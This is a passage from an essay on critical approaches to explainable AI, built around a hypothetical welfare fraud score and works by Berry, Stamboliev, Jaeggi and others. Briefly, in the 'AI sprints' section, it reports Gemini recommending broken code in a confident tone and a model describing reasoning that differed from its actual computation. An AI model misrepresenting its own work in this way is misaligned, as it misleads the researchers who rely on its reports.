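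A city also cannot make up for this by asking the general public. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between waiting longer for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from an AI that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical, but the results support consulting claimants separately, because a representative sample would mostly consist of people who misjudge what claimants want.

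In January 2024, soon after the Smart Check pilot ended, Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council, which represented claimants, on the grounds that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). No evidence ties this to Smart Check, and the city committed to consulting claimants' organisations until a new system was ready. The rules for the successor body bar former members of the old council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This may be an ordinary limit on how long anyone can serve, but it also excludes the members who had told the city to stop Smart Check.

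## Critical reflexivity, and whether explanation tools can serve it

Amsterdam officials wanted to know which benefit applications to investigate and how to choose them fairly. Anke van der Vliet said she wished the city had worked on benefit levels and paperwork, which it had not asked its advisers about. Her remark challenged the officials' assumption that the way to deal with errors in a benefits system is to check the applicants.

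*Critical reflexivity* means examining a system along with the assumptions, interests and tools one brings to it. A reflexive critic asks what the officials took for granted, and then what the criticism takes for granted.

### Whose lateness?

In the invented city's data, a late report counts against the claimant. The tool treats lateness as a fact about the claimant and not about the office, even though the city sets the deadline. If the council moved the deadline from the tenth of the month to the third, many people would become late without changing anything they do, and their scores would rise. Lateness also depends on how long the form is, when the office posted it and how soon the mailroom stamps it on return.

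Part of the answer is how the city laid out its data. Each row is a claimant, and the label records whether investigators found fraud by that claimant, so the model can only learn differences between claimants. If each row were an office, and the label recorded how many payments the office got wrong, the same files might show which offices send out forms too late to be returned on time. Nobody built that table, because the council had promised voters to cut losses from fraud. SHAP's figure of 0.35 for lateness is correct about the model, but it doesn't help answer this question because SHAP starts from the columns the city chose.

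The city could still answer the question by comparing lateness between offices that use the same form, or by looking at what happened the last time a deadline moved. If the same people are late whatever the office does, a critic should accept that lateness reflects something about them. A tenants' association that already dislikes the welfare office should be especially careful here, because it would prefer to find the office at fault.

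The tool may also cause the late reports it counts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that risk tools such as COMPAS may cause some of the reoffending they predict. They therefore ask for *explainability-in-context*, an account of how a tool causally interacts with the institutions around it. Suppose the city picks a punctual claimant who shares an address for one of its 200 random checks. Finding the bank records takes a week, so the next report is late and the score jumps from 0.30 to 0.80. An ordinary explanation would list the late report as a cause of the new score, while an explanation in context would add that the city's check caused the late report.

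### Doubt, audits and literacy

Being critical involves more than being sceptical, though people often use "critical" to mean just that. A sceptic only withholds belief until the evidence is good enough. Someone can doubt that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of fraud without ever wondering why the city scores claimants. Sceptics can also doubt everyone else's assumptions without questioning their own.

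An audit compares a system with a standard set beforehand, as Amsterdam's staff did when they counted wrongful flags by nationality. A reflexive critic would ask why they chose those groups and that measure. This matters because the gap between parents and non-parents grew while nobody was looking at it. But without the count, nobody would have known about the bias against non-Dutch applicants, so reflexivity is a poor substitute for auditing.

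AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and skill in using it. A claimant could have both and still believe that only engineers are entitled to judge a fraud model. Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, treats media education as a warning because school curricula have often focused on technical skills and neglected ideology and values. She wants citizens to learn to question the authority of whoever explains AI to them.

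*Immanent critique* measures a practice against its own claims and standards. An immanent critic of the fraud score starts from the mayor's announcement that it protects honest claimants, and points to the 200 investigations that found nothing. The city can't dismiss this standard as somebody else's politics, as it might dismiss criticism from someone who thinks the state should pay everyone an income without conditions. An auditor may use the same standard but takes it as settled, whereas an immanent critic may conclude that the practice could never meet it, or that the standard is too narrow. The method is less useful when a city promises nothing, because the critic then has few claims to test.

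### A question about power becomes a question about opacity

Stamboliev's main objection to XAI is that it *depoliticises* disputes. Her example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A common account is that the algorithm was opaque, and that officials should have had it explained to them before they used it. In her view, this account suggests that a repaired and well-explained version would have been fine, and distracts people from asking why the tax authority used such a system on parents and who could have stopped it.

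XAI researchers mostly work on the opacity that comes from complexity. Stamboliev is more worried about the opacity people create when they choose what to withhold. The scandal supports her concern, because it emerged that the government had promised rewards for uncovering fraud. Those rewards gave officials a reason to carry on, and no explanation of the model's output would have revealed them.

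She thinks developers and decision-makers would have needed explanations to step in early, though she can only speculate about whether they would have done so. She expects that explanations would have changed little for the parents, who had no means of intervening. The French benefits score counts against any stronger version of her objection, because campaigners there used the weights in the code to make a political argument. Technical information seems to depoliticise a dispute mainly when it is the only answer given.

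Stamboliev wants people to debate a system before it is used, perhaps through a public vote or a trial that citizens evaluate. She points to a council of Berlin residents, selected by lot, that deliberates on climate policy. Her most encouraging case is an algorithm that Austria's employment service, AMS, planned to use to recommend training and jobs. Early tests showed that it discriminated, especially against women and people over 50, and by her account opposition from journalists, campaign groups and researchers kept it out of use. Technical evidence therefore contributed to this outcome, along with protest. She would probably agree, because she wants XAI to be one part of a wider literacy, though she admits she does not know who would organise it.

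### The interpreter's trap

An explanation can mislead officials, as well as claimants, about their position. The term *interpreter's trap* describes what happens to officials who must act on a score. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, a researcher's summary of an article in the journal *AI & Society*, develops the idea from the use of COMPAS in US courts. A judge may know that the score rests on data containing old biases, and is formally free to ignore the score. But a judge who departs from it has to defend a personal opinion against something that looks scientific.

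The same imbalance would affect the city's caseworkers. A caseworker who follows a score of 0.80 and finds nothing can point to the score, but one who closes the file despite the score and misses a fraud can cite only their own judgement. Following the score is therefore safer for the caseworker, whether or not it is more accurate. A post-hoc explanation makes it safer still, because the caseworker can write "late reports, shared address" in the file, which reads like a finding about the claimant but only records what raised the score. The article calls this "accountability washing" and warns that rationales written by a language model could be more persuasive without being any more faithful.

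Managers can take the same comfort from explanations. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes boards that commission dashboards to show that their AI is fair, and reports research in which models looked neutral on such dashboards while their decisions stayed biased. Lawyers have begun to ask whether such explanations should be required. Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability should not be a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, unless it meets certain conditions, and that current methods often fail to meet them and possibly always will.

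Officials do not always follow the incentive that the interpreter's trap describes. Allegheny's call screeners overruled their tool often enough to narrow the racial gap it would otherwise have produced. The trap can also occur without XAI. The Dutch benefits staff who searched extra carefully to confirm a high-risk label had received no explanation for it.

The article's proposed solution is to use readable "glass-box" models and give people an effective right to contest the results. It rightly concedes that readable models are not sufficient. The fraud model's four-row table is as readable as a model can be, but a caseworker could still use it to avoid responsibility for a decision. Requiring caseworkers to give reasons for following a score, as well as for departing from it, might do more good. Amsterdam's checklist for staff who reviewed flagged applications came close to this.

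### Holding explainability to its promises

Critics can also use the promises of explainability to challenge how institutions practise it. Berry makes this kind of immanent critique in arguing for a social right to explanation, taking the principle behind the EU's legal right and asking why it should apply only to individual data subjects.

DARPA's programme can be read in the same way. In a passage Stamboliev quotes, Gunning and Aha wrote that the target of XAI is an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions "and therefore needs to understand the system's justification". They had analysts and operators in mind, but a welfare claimant also depends heavily on the city's decision, so by this wording the claimant should be central to the field.

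Some XAI researchers have turned this sort of criticism on their own work. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, recall a study in which neurosurgeons used an AI model to help them grade brain tumours on MRI scans. The model's explanation was a patch of colour over the regions that most influenced its prediction. One surgeon said, "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything," and compared this to asking which part of a car makes it move and seeing a picture of the dashboard, with a little red on the accelerator and some more on various buttons. The surgeon had tried to match the colour to central necrosis, an important sign in tumour grading, but gave up because there was more necrosis in an uncoloured area.

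Jin and colleagues mainly blame power, though a better picture might have helped. They cite interviews with 12 practitioners on AI projects for social good in the Global South, many of whom said they used XAI mostly because it helped them publish papers. Researchers whose careers depend on other researchers will tend to design explanations for them. Jin and colleagues recommend asking "for whom?" and "who can be put at risk?" at every design choice, and giving a method's limits as much attention as its performance. The surgeons could at least have told the researchers that the tool was useless and gone back to reading scans themselves.

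### Rhetoric, in Aristotle's sense

If explanations persuade people, we can ask what kind of persuasion a city should allow. In *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, Reijers (2026) accepts that XAI is rhetoric but denies that this makes it undesirable. Plato had condemned rhetoric, but Reijers takes from Aristotle's reply the idea that it can cure political life as well as poison it. Citizens used rhetoric in court, at public events and in the assembly.

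These settings correspond to Aristotle's three kinds of speech, which Reijers, Matzner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability, Temporality, and Civic Virtue*, apply to explanations of AI:

- *Forensic* speech is about the past and needs proof. Were the claimant's reports late?
- *Epideictic* speech is about the present and assigns praise or blame. Is the claimant at fault?
- *Deliberative* speech is about the future and argues for a course of action. Should the city go on scoring claimants?

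The scheme is useful because letters about automated decisions tend to mix its categories. "Your reports were late" is a forensic statement, and the city can prove it. But the city uses it to support a guess about fraud that nobody has found yet, in a tone that implies blame. Proving that the reports were late does not settle whether the claimant deserves blame, or whether the city should keep using the fraud score. Reijers and colleagues also argue that the requirements should become stricter as AI moves further into politics, so a city would need a much better explanation for keeping its fraud score than for sending one letter.

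For Reijers, XAI is good rhetoric when it cultivates the civic virtues that suit the setting. When it fails, it can lead to domination or conformism, or make people politically recalcitrant. This standard is hard to apply because nobody has a measure of whether an explanation has made its reader a better citizen. A cruder but feasible test would be to plant errors in decisions and count how many people object.

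*Rhetorical XAI* (Liu, Su and Lease, 2025) takes a more commercial approach to rhetoric, exploring how rhetorical design could help explain AI's benefits as well as its use. This may help someone deciding whether to adopt a tool. But claimants can't choose whether the fraud score is used, so a letter explaining its benefits to them would be close to advertising.

### Studying up, and building with cardboard

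In *Careful Explanations*, a short outline of a feminist approach to XAI, State and Fahimi ask whether explanation methods reinforce power relations or help people challenge them. They borrow anthropologist Laura Nader's idea of "studying up", which means researching people with power instead of, as usual, people without it. The fraud score rates claimants, so explaining it is studying down. Researchers could study up by using a table with a row for each office, and SHAP could explain an office's score as readily as a claimant's. This may be the simplest way to use an explanation tool for critique, because it requires no new method, only access to the records.

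In *Matters of Explanation*, another feminist work, Klumbytė and Draude question the assumption that people understand a system purely through reasoning, and describe two objects that people can handle.

One came out of a 2025 workshop on explaining large language models. A group of five, including both researchers, chose to explain *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then draws a word using those probabilities. Before drawing, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the model picks the most likely word even more often. At T = 2 they become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the model picks one of the other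 two words almost half the time.

The group built a pinball machine out of cardboard, wooden sticks and sponge. When a player lifted a gate, three felt balls, each standing for a word, dropped through a field of pins towards a funnel. The first to arrive completed a line of a poem. With few pins, the middle ball, which stood for the likeliest word, tended to win. Adding pins represented a higher temperature. The builders found that felt balls roll poorly, and they argued about whether the machine had to represent temperature accurately or only give the general idea. Klumbytė and Draude came to think of a language model as a "probability machine", in contrast to the popular idea of a search engine or a source of truth.

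The artist Mika Satomi made the other object, a musical instrument, from used stuffed animals filled with conductive wool. Machine-learning software turned the position and pressure of a player's touch into eerie, human-sounding vowels. Some touches had set sounds, and the software predicted sounds for the rest. To play it, Klumbytė held it against the body, squeezed it and stroked it. Klumbytė noticed patterns, though they were sometimes hard to repeat, and reports gaining a "feeling for the machine".

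These findings are the makers' own impressions, and Klumbytė and Draude say that the examples are not full case studies. Nobody checked whether the pinball builders understood temperature better than people who had read about it for ten minutes. Neither object deals with who runs a model and for what purpose, though the method might do so if applied to a different subject. If claimants and clerks laid out on a table every step that a form takes, from the printer to the mailroom's stamp, they would have a good chance of finding out where the delays occur.

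### Whether the explanation is in the model

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), researchers at Sony AI, reject the idea that an explanation already exists inside a model, ready to be extracted. ("Immanent" here means inside the model and is unrelated to immanent critique.) They build on the philosopher Karen Barad, who denies that an observer, an instrument and an observed object exist as separate things before a measurement. Barad argues that the measurement draws the boundaries between them, and calls this an *agential cut*.

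In XAI, this means that an explanation arises from a model, a tool, a person and a setting together. Morreale and colleagues compare an explanation method to diffraction, in which overlapping waves produce a pattern that neither would make alone. They would study where several explanations agree and conflict. Engineers, by contrast, often treat a method as a lens that shows what is in the model, or as a mirror that shows it with some distortion. Morreale and colleagues also conclude that choosing a tool is an ethical act, because each tool makes some interpretations possible and excludes others.

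Part of their evidence comes from a close reading of interpretability research. Researchers tracing circuits in a language model had grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues looked at what activated these features and found that some responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. This is a good observation, but it is hard to reconcile with their theory. The label is misleading only if there is a fact about which words activate those features that doesn't depend on the observer. Similarly, removing the late reports lowers the claimant's score by 0.50 for anyone who runs the fraud model. People do differ over which of the many such facts to call "the explanation", and that more modest claim is enough to support the point about ethics.

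Their proposed interface for a music-generating system is easier to defend. A developer who wants to know what the model has learned about the word "sacred" asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then changes "sacred" to "religious", then removes recordings from a particular region from the training data, while various listeners annotate the results. The developer might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data include one region's music. This result is hypothetical, since nobody has built or tested the interface. But the procedure varies the training data, which SHAP and LIME leave fixed. The city could likewise retrain its fraud model without the crowded homes that investigators had chosen to visit, and see whether a shared address still counted against anyone.

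### Critics who open the model

Humanities scholars have begun to study what models encode about a culture. At the AI Forensics symposium, Leonardo Impett presented work on CLIP, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, titled "Models of vision or visual culture?" The question is whether such a model has learned to see or has learned how people tend to picture and describe things. Some existing tools suit this question well. Morreale and colleagues describe one in which a researcher supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, and measures how much the model relies on that concept to recognise a zebra. A historian could supply photographs of poor housing and measure how much a model relies on that concept when it labels a home "neglected".

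This would improve on much existing criticism, according to Offert and Dhaliwal (2025). In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, they object that critics, themselves included, often type in one prompt, get a foolish answer and judge the whole system by it. The same prompt may give a different answer next time. Critics also made much of image generators that drew hands with too many fingers, and then newer models drew the hands correctly. Even Turing, whose 1950 test is the ancestor of such challenges, predicted how the *average* questioner would do over five minutes, which takes many trials to establish.

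Offert and Dhaliwal also think that critics call AI a "black box" too readily, since anyone who believes it has a reason not to look inside. They add that XAI researchers have an interest in the same description, because it creates demand for methods of opening the box. This criticism fits IBM's web page on explainable AI, which they quote, but not Rudin, who would rather nobody used black boxes. Offert and Dhaliwal want critics to learn more from technical fields while reading AI systems as closely as they would read a novel, paying attention to how the parts depend on one another.

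People who can look inside an AI system may still be unable to change it. In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon the idea of an *open machine*, which its users can adjust, repair and extend. They think XAI could help to open AI systems if people also gain the ability to question and influence them. Otherwise it may create an illusion of understanding. The article's plain-language summary gives the example of scholarly papers that come with AI-generated summaries. According to a footnote, the plain-language summary was also generated by AI, and an author checked it.

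### AI sprints, and who checks the critic

*AI Sprints* (Berry, 2025) proposes a way for critics to use language models and keep their own judgement. A scholar works with a model on a body of material in short bursts of research, of perhaps one to five days. The idea adapts book sprints, in which groups wrote a book together in a few days, and data sprints, in which mixed teams analysed digital data.

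In a sprint, the researcher chooses a question and a theory and writes a prompt. The model processes the material into what Berry calls *intermediate objects*, such as summary tables or sorted excerpts. The researcher examines these for patterns and omissions, then revises the prompt and starts again. The intermediate objects are meant to let the researcher, and anyone else, dispute a step before it is hidden in a conclusion.

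Berry learned the risks by building software with Google's Gemini. In the first attempt, the model produced increasingly complicated and broken code and recommended it in a cheerful tone. Berry calls this the *competence effect*, in which a model's fluent, confident output hides its lack of ability. It encourages *cognitive delegation*, in which researchers hand over their judgement without noticing. The second attempt went better because Berry spotted the fault and told the model what to do instead. But at around 1,000 lines of code the model began to lose track of versions, and managing it took up much of the effort that using it had saved.

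Newer models handle programs of that length easily. This reduces the nuisance but probably makes delegation more tempting, since Berry could at least tell from broken code that something was wrong. There is no such sign when a model interprets badly. Berry imagines a researcher who asks a model to sort interviews about insecure work and gets themes such as "financial stress" and "wellbeing". These look sensible, but they may come from the management literature and self-help books in the training data, and they leave out employers and capitalism.

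The same could happen to campaigners in the invented city. Suppose they ask a model to sort 300 letters from claimants, and one of its categories is "missed deadlines". The model puts letters about forms that the office lost in this category, along with letters from people who forgot. The campaigners set out to ask why the city treats lateness as a fact about claimants, but this category builds the same assumption into their own analysis.

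Berry recommends four habits: naming the theory before asking for any analysis, asking for several alternative schemes, asking the model what criteria it used, and treating everything it produces as provisional. The last is sound, but the other three are weaker than they look. A model told to apply Bourdieu's sociology will find Bourdieu's concepts whether or not they fit, and three schemes from one model may share an assumption. The model's account of its criteria may not match what it did. Anthropic's model, for example, described carrying the one in a sum it had computed another way.

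This could lead to an endless regress. To criticise the city's model, the campaigners use another model. To check that one, they need their own categories, which they may have picked up from articles that a language model helped to write. Critics have always borrowed ideas, but many may now borrow them from the same few commercial systems, and so make the same mistakes at the same time. Berry sees a related danger in working alone with a model, because data sprints forced people with different training to argue with each other. He does not measure how far models shape critics' judgement, and his evidence comes from one software project.

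The campaigners can stop the regress for practical purposes with a check that does not share the model's assumptions, even if it has assumptions of its own. Two people could each sort 60 of the letters by hand before seeing the model's categories, then compare all three results. If both had put 15 letters under "the office lost my form" and the model had no such category, the campaigners would know what it had missed. They could also show the categories to the claimants who wrote the letters, since some will remember posting the form. They might decide to sort all 300 letters by hand anyway, because Berry warns that commercial AI platforms may be unsuitable for research on marginalised communities, whose private information could end up with the company.

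## The proposal of explainable forms of life

After reading 300 letters from claimants, the campaigners would know about the fraud model and also about claimants' lives: how they get their forms back on time, whom they live with and why, and what they do when the money stops. In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, Berry (2025) proposes that explanation should deal with this wider setting and help people build "explainable forms of life". A form of life is, roughly, a connected set of social practices and the understandings that hold them together. Family life is an example, and so, perhaps, is getting by on benefits in an expensive city.

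Berry writes that explainability and interpretability "need to be retooled to develop critical reflexivity", while leaving room for human agency and democratic participation in shaping technology. Engineers built these tools to explain what models do. Berry wants them to help people question the practices that models have become part of, including their own ways of thinking.

Berry's article uses the phrase "explainable forms of life" three times, once in the last main section and twice in the conclusion, without defining it. He credits it to *Algorithm and code*, a chapter he wrote for a 2024 handbook on public policy and AI. According to *AI and transparency* by Aula and Erkkilä (2024), another chapter in that handbook, people who call for transparency often assume it leads to accountability. Berry's proposal makes more sense as a rejection of that assumption. The proposal also has roots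 in a Frankfurt research project, on which he lectured in 2019. *Prof. David M. Berry* (2024), a page about the project, states that he planned to study explainability both as a technical project and as a "normative justification".

Most of the 2025 article describes the problem that explainable forms of life are supposed to answer.

### The Inversion

In 2013, bots posing as people generated as much YouTube traffic as people did. Some employees feared that the company's fraud detection would start treating bot behaviour as real and human behaviour as fake, a reversal they called "the inversion". Berry applies the term, as "the Inversion", to culture as a whole. He argues that machine-made text, images and music are becoming hard to tell from human work and are changing what people mean by "authentic". He suggests that we are entering an era in which people will assume that a machine made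 something unless someone proves otherwise.

He compares a generated song to a rearranged chord. A pianist who plays the notes C–E–G as E–G–C is still playing a C major chord, but with a different note at the bottom. A generated song likewise keeps the familiar form of a song but comes about in a different way.

Berry thinks the Inversion also affects people's minds. Marxists use *false consciousness* for a mistaken view of society that hides how society works. In what Berry calls *post-consciousness*, people misread reality, and constant contact with generated material has also made their consciousness itself partly synthetic. His examples are trance-like addiction to TikTok and the rise of fake news.

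The evidence for this is thin, and much of it concerns something else. YouTube's bots watched videos but did not make them. On Spotify, people have uploaded large amounts of machine-composed background music and used fake listeners to stream it and earn royalties. Berry cites an estimate that up to 10% of streams in 2021 might have come from such fake listening, which would mean that at least 90% did not. He also cites Meta's removal of 1.6 billion fake accounts in one quarter of 2022, and infers that fake engagement may exceed human interaction. But the number of accounts removed does not show how many remained or how active the removed accounts had been.

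These cases show that fake audiences are common and can be profitable, but not that generated culture is changing people's idea of authenticity, which is the more interesting claim. Berry's observation that his undergraduates would rather ask a language model than use a search engine or a dictionary is more relevant to that claim, but it comes from one teacher's experience. He acknowledges that the effects on how societies remember their past need more empirical work.

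Berry (2026) concedes in *Inversions and Vectors* that the original concept "conflated" three things, and separates them using German terms that Marx used. *Umschlag* is the crossing of a threshold, here the point at which so much material is synthetic that people stop assuming a human made it. *Verkehrung* is a reversal in which the product controls the producer, as when a designer only chooses among a machine's outputs. *Verwandlung* is a change of form that hides what has changed, as with the chord.

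Separating the three claims is useful because each needs different evidence. A researcher could estimate the share of new images that machines make, observe what designers now do at work, or test whether listeners can tell generated songs from others and whether they care. Berry insists, however, that the three depend on one another. He also suggests that we may already have crossed the threshold, and that the *Umschlag* is the moment when people recognise this. That makes the claim harder to test, because anyone who found no sudden change in the figures might have looked too late.

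Post-consciousness is even harder to test. People's thoughts have always been full of other people's words, many of them from advertisers and newspapers. Berry would need to show that a machine's words shape the mind differently, and he cites no study showing this.

The proposal does not depend on most of this diagnosis. The city's fraud model does not generate songs or pictures, and claimants would need to understand its place in their lives even if no AI did.

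### Constellational analysis

Berry studies the Inversion through *constellational analysis*, a method drawn from the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote about the shopping arcades of nineteenth-century Paris. Benjamin treated the arcades as places where architecture, trade, ways of seeing and shared experience became visible together. Berry treats computer systems the same way. For an image generator, a critic would examine the training data and its biases, the assumptions in the mathematics, the way the interface steers users, the jobs the tool changes and the style of the pictures. Berry argues that none of these alone would reveal how the system works as ideology.

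A constellation for the fraud score might include the investigators' habit of visiting crowded homes, the 0.60 threshold, the supplier's contract, the deadline for reports and rent levels. Rent is not part of the model, but it may be the main reason claimants share addresses, and a critic who examined only the software would miss it.

The method has no rule for what to leave out. An engineer can test whether a feature matters by changing it, but a critic who adds the architecture of the welfare office to the constellation has no similar way to test whether it is relevant. It would be reasonable to include only things that should make a checkable difference. For example, if rents matter, claimants in cheaper districts should share addresses less often and the city should investigate fewer of them, which it could check in its records.

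### A way of interpreting or a way of living

When Berry first uses the phrase, he suggests that explainable forms of life could be "interpretative frameworks". He compares them to counterpoint, music in which several melodies run at once and a listener can follow each one as well as the whole. Read this way, the phrase refers to methods of understanding computational life. Constellational analysis and a good university course would both count. Berry does want universities to protect time for slow, critical thought about AI.

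In the conclusion, however, explainable forms of life are something people build. His examples include federated social networks and the permacomputing movement, which favours computers that people can repair and keep for a long time. Here the phrase seems to mean ways of living whose computational parts people can understand and change.

The difference matters to the claimant, who could learn to interpret the welfare office well and still get the same letter next month. If the aim is a different way of living, someone has to change the welfare office.

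Berry's examples suit this more practical meaning. Mastodon is a federated network of many separate servers that exchange posts, each with its own operators and rules. Its home feed shows posts in chronological order, so the complete explanation for why a post appeared is that someone the user follows wrote or shared it. Users who dislike their server's rules can move to another server or set one up. Mastodon is therefore easier to explain and to change than a feed ranked by a company's model.

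But these examples don't apply well to the city. A welfare claimant can't switch to an office with better rules without moving home, and few people on Mastodon want to run a server. People who can't leave a system need some say in how it works. Berry lists other tactics that come closer to this, such as coordinated strikes against exploitative platforms and campaigns aimed at legislative hearings, but he says little about how people would govern what they won.

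### Jaeggi: practices that can fail

Berry takes his idea of a form of life from the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018). By his account, Jaeggi sees forms of life as "inertial bundles of social practices" that developed to solve problems societies faced. The practices form a bundle because they support one another. In family life, for example, people bring up children, share money and look after the sick, and a change in one of these practices affects the rest. The bundles are inertial because people carry on with the practices out of habit, even when the practices have stopped working well.

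If a form of life is an attempt to solve problems, people can criticise it for failing to solve them. Jaeggi's critic practises immanent critique of a way of living, asking whether a practice solves the problem it exists to solve or has begun to make it worse. This approach avoids both measuring every way of living against one ideal and treating ways of living as matters of taste that nobody may question.

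Suppose the city's housing office advises people on low incomes to share flats because rents are high, but its welfare office counts a shared address against them. A claimant who follows the housing office's advice then looks more suspicious to the welfare office. Each rule might look defensible to the officials who apply it, and each office could meet its own targets. People can see the failure only when they consider the two practices together, as parts of how poor people manage to live in this city.

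### Wittgenstein: where explanation stops

Berry's adjective "explainable" sounds odd beside the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's use of "form of life", a term his later work made famous. In one of his examples, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008. The teacher can correct the pupil and explain why, but will eventually run out of reasons. "I have reached bedrock, and my spade is turned," Wittgenstein writes, and he is then inclined to say that this is simply what he does.

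In *Wittgenstein and Forms of Life*, Donatelli (2023) uses such passages to show how Wittgenstein opposed the urge to explain human activities from outside. People kiss the picture of someone they love without expecting the kiss to affect that person, and a theory of what the kiss achieves would miss what it means. Wittgenstein thought philosophers should describe how such things fit together in people's lives, without trying to explain them further. People can explain things to each other because they share a form of life, in which they already count, greet and complain in similar ways. There is nothing more basic that could explain the form of life itself.

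On this account, "explainable form of life" comes close to a contradiction. Donatelli's article contains the material for two replies, one of them from Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher who drew heavily on Wittgenstein. Cavell imagines a child asking why some people are poor and others rich. The adult may run out of reasons but be unwilling to answer "this is what I do". The adult can instead ask how the culture came to be this way and what its conventions are for. For Cavell, reaching bedrock, where reasons run out, can be a reason to reconsider how people live.

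The other reply comes from Wittgenstein's remarks on boilers. Engineers calculate how thick a boiler's walls should be, and fewer boilers explode than when people relied on hunches. Wittgenstein doubts that people's reason for thinking is generally that they have found it useful, but he accepts that it sometimes is, as with boilers. The fraud score is much more like the boiler calculation than the kiss. The city adopted it recently, for a purpose, and could drop it next week. A claimant can therefore ask the city to explain the score without asking anyone to explain why people live together or help each other.

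Wittgenstein's preference for description would suit Berry's purposes up to a point. Wittgenstein believed that people overlook the most important aspects of things because they are so familiar, so a philosopher needs to better arrange what everyone can already see rather than discover anything new. This is true of part of the welfare case, since everyone at the office knows that the forms go out late. But the 0.60 threshold goes unnoticed because it is in a file that claimants have never seen, and nobody can describe it well until the city discloses it.

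Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from Wittgenstein. People use words correctly without being able to state a complete rule for doing so, and deep-learning systems also classify things without such a rule. Demichelis concludes that full explainability is out of reach and that people can have only partial interpretations. This conclusion depends on a strict definition of explainability as mathematical freedom from ambiguity. The four-row fraud table meets even that standard, but a large language model does not. People who live with language models will probably have to keep revising their understanding of them, since there will be no final explanation.

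### The argument behind the proposal

Berry does not set out his reasoning step by step. A fair reconstruction might be:

1. Computation partly makes up many of the practices people live by.
2. People can criticise practices from within, by asking whether they solve the problems they are for.
3. To do this, critics must understand the part that computation plays in a practice.
4. Present methods of explanation account only for a model's outputs.
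5. Explanation should therefore address the practice.

Computation makes up some practices and only assists others, and one way to tell is to ask what would remain without the software. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, its caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves, so the practice survived. Spotify's royalties would not survive, because without software to count streams there would be nothing to pay for or fake. The hypothetical fraud score is somewhere in between. The city could check claims without it, but at present anyone who scores above 0.60 becomes a suspect, even if no official believes they did anything wrong. The first step therefore holds only for some practices, and critics have to check which kind they are dealing with. Berry's language about computation reconstructing reality makes this easy to forget.

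Criticism from within depends on knowing what problem a practice is meant to solve, and officials may not have an answer. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* points out that many policies leave their aims unstated because they began as compromises between people who wanted different things. Some councillors may have voted for fraud checks to save money, and others to keep the public willing to pay for benefits. The checks could succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Explaining the model better will not resolve this, as Brookings also notes. Jaeggi's method does not resolve it either, although a critic who asks what the checks are for may at least force the disagreement into the open. The drawback is that a council sometimes needs a vague compromise to pass anything at all.

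The weakest step in the proposal is the claim that critics must understand the computation. The challengers of SyRI won in court without that understanding. Understanding the computation seems to matter less for stopping a system than for repairing it or designing a better one.

Berry's later work also casts doubt on whether critics *can* understand AI. *Vector Theory* (Berry, 2026) argues that AI has moved from symbols that people can read to *vectors*, lists of numbers that position each word relative to others. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". A word such as "Iranian" may end up close to "terrorism" because of the texts in the training data, although no engineer decided that it should. Berry calls the opacity of such models "ontological", meaning that better interpretability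 methods will not remove it, because the numbers do not encode knowledge that anyone could decode. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020) makes a related point about deep learning, whose procedures are "no longer constrained by human modes of representation".

Opacity of this kind does not appear to be total, because Anthropic's researchers correctly predicted how swapping the Texas features would change their model's answer. If it were total, nobody could build the explainable way of living with language models that the proposal calls for. Berry accepts that such work has identified isolated circuits, but he objects that companies which study their own models are engaged in "capital developing better instrumentation for its own infrastructure", and he leaves open whether the research could ever make models accountable. Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, and a good reason to want outsiders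 to do the same work, but the result of the experiment does not depend on who funded it.

A better defence of the proposal is that critics need to know only what role a model plays, not how it works inside. They can find out what goes into it, what officials do with the result, and who is harmed by its mistakes. The third step would be sounder if it were limited to the claim that critics do better with this knowledge than without it.

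Berry's complaint that present methods explain only outputs is fair to most of XAI, but others have made it too. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations mostly cover only outputs, at least as a city would use them in letters. Circuit tracing goes further by examining what happens inside the model. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen have already asked for explanations that cover a tool's effects on the institutions around it, and Pamuk for justifications of whole systems. Demichelis quotes Fabio Paglieri, who finds it surprising that researchers so rarely try to explain who gains or loses when AI systems work.

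With these repairs, the argument supports the more modest conclusion that explanation should address the practice as well as the model, particularly when people want to change a practice that has become hard to separate from computation. The argument gives no reason to stop explaining outputs, since a claimant whose file contains the wrong address still needs to be told about the error.

### What it would add to the city's justification

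The city's one-page justification already covers much of the practice, from the promise to voters to the committee accountable for the scheme. Someone who wanted an explainable form of life would have to show what the justification leaves out.

Pamuk's system-level justification leaves out the conflict between the two offices because it takes one system at a time. Even if the welfare committee defends the fraud score and the housing committee defends its advice on flats honestly and well, a claimant still has to live with both, along with rent, transport and the job centre's requirements. Pamuk does ask officials to justify a system's effects on society, so a conscientious official might discover the conflict, but claimants would probably notice it sooner because it affects them directly.

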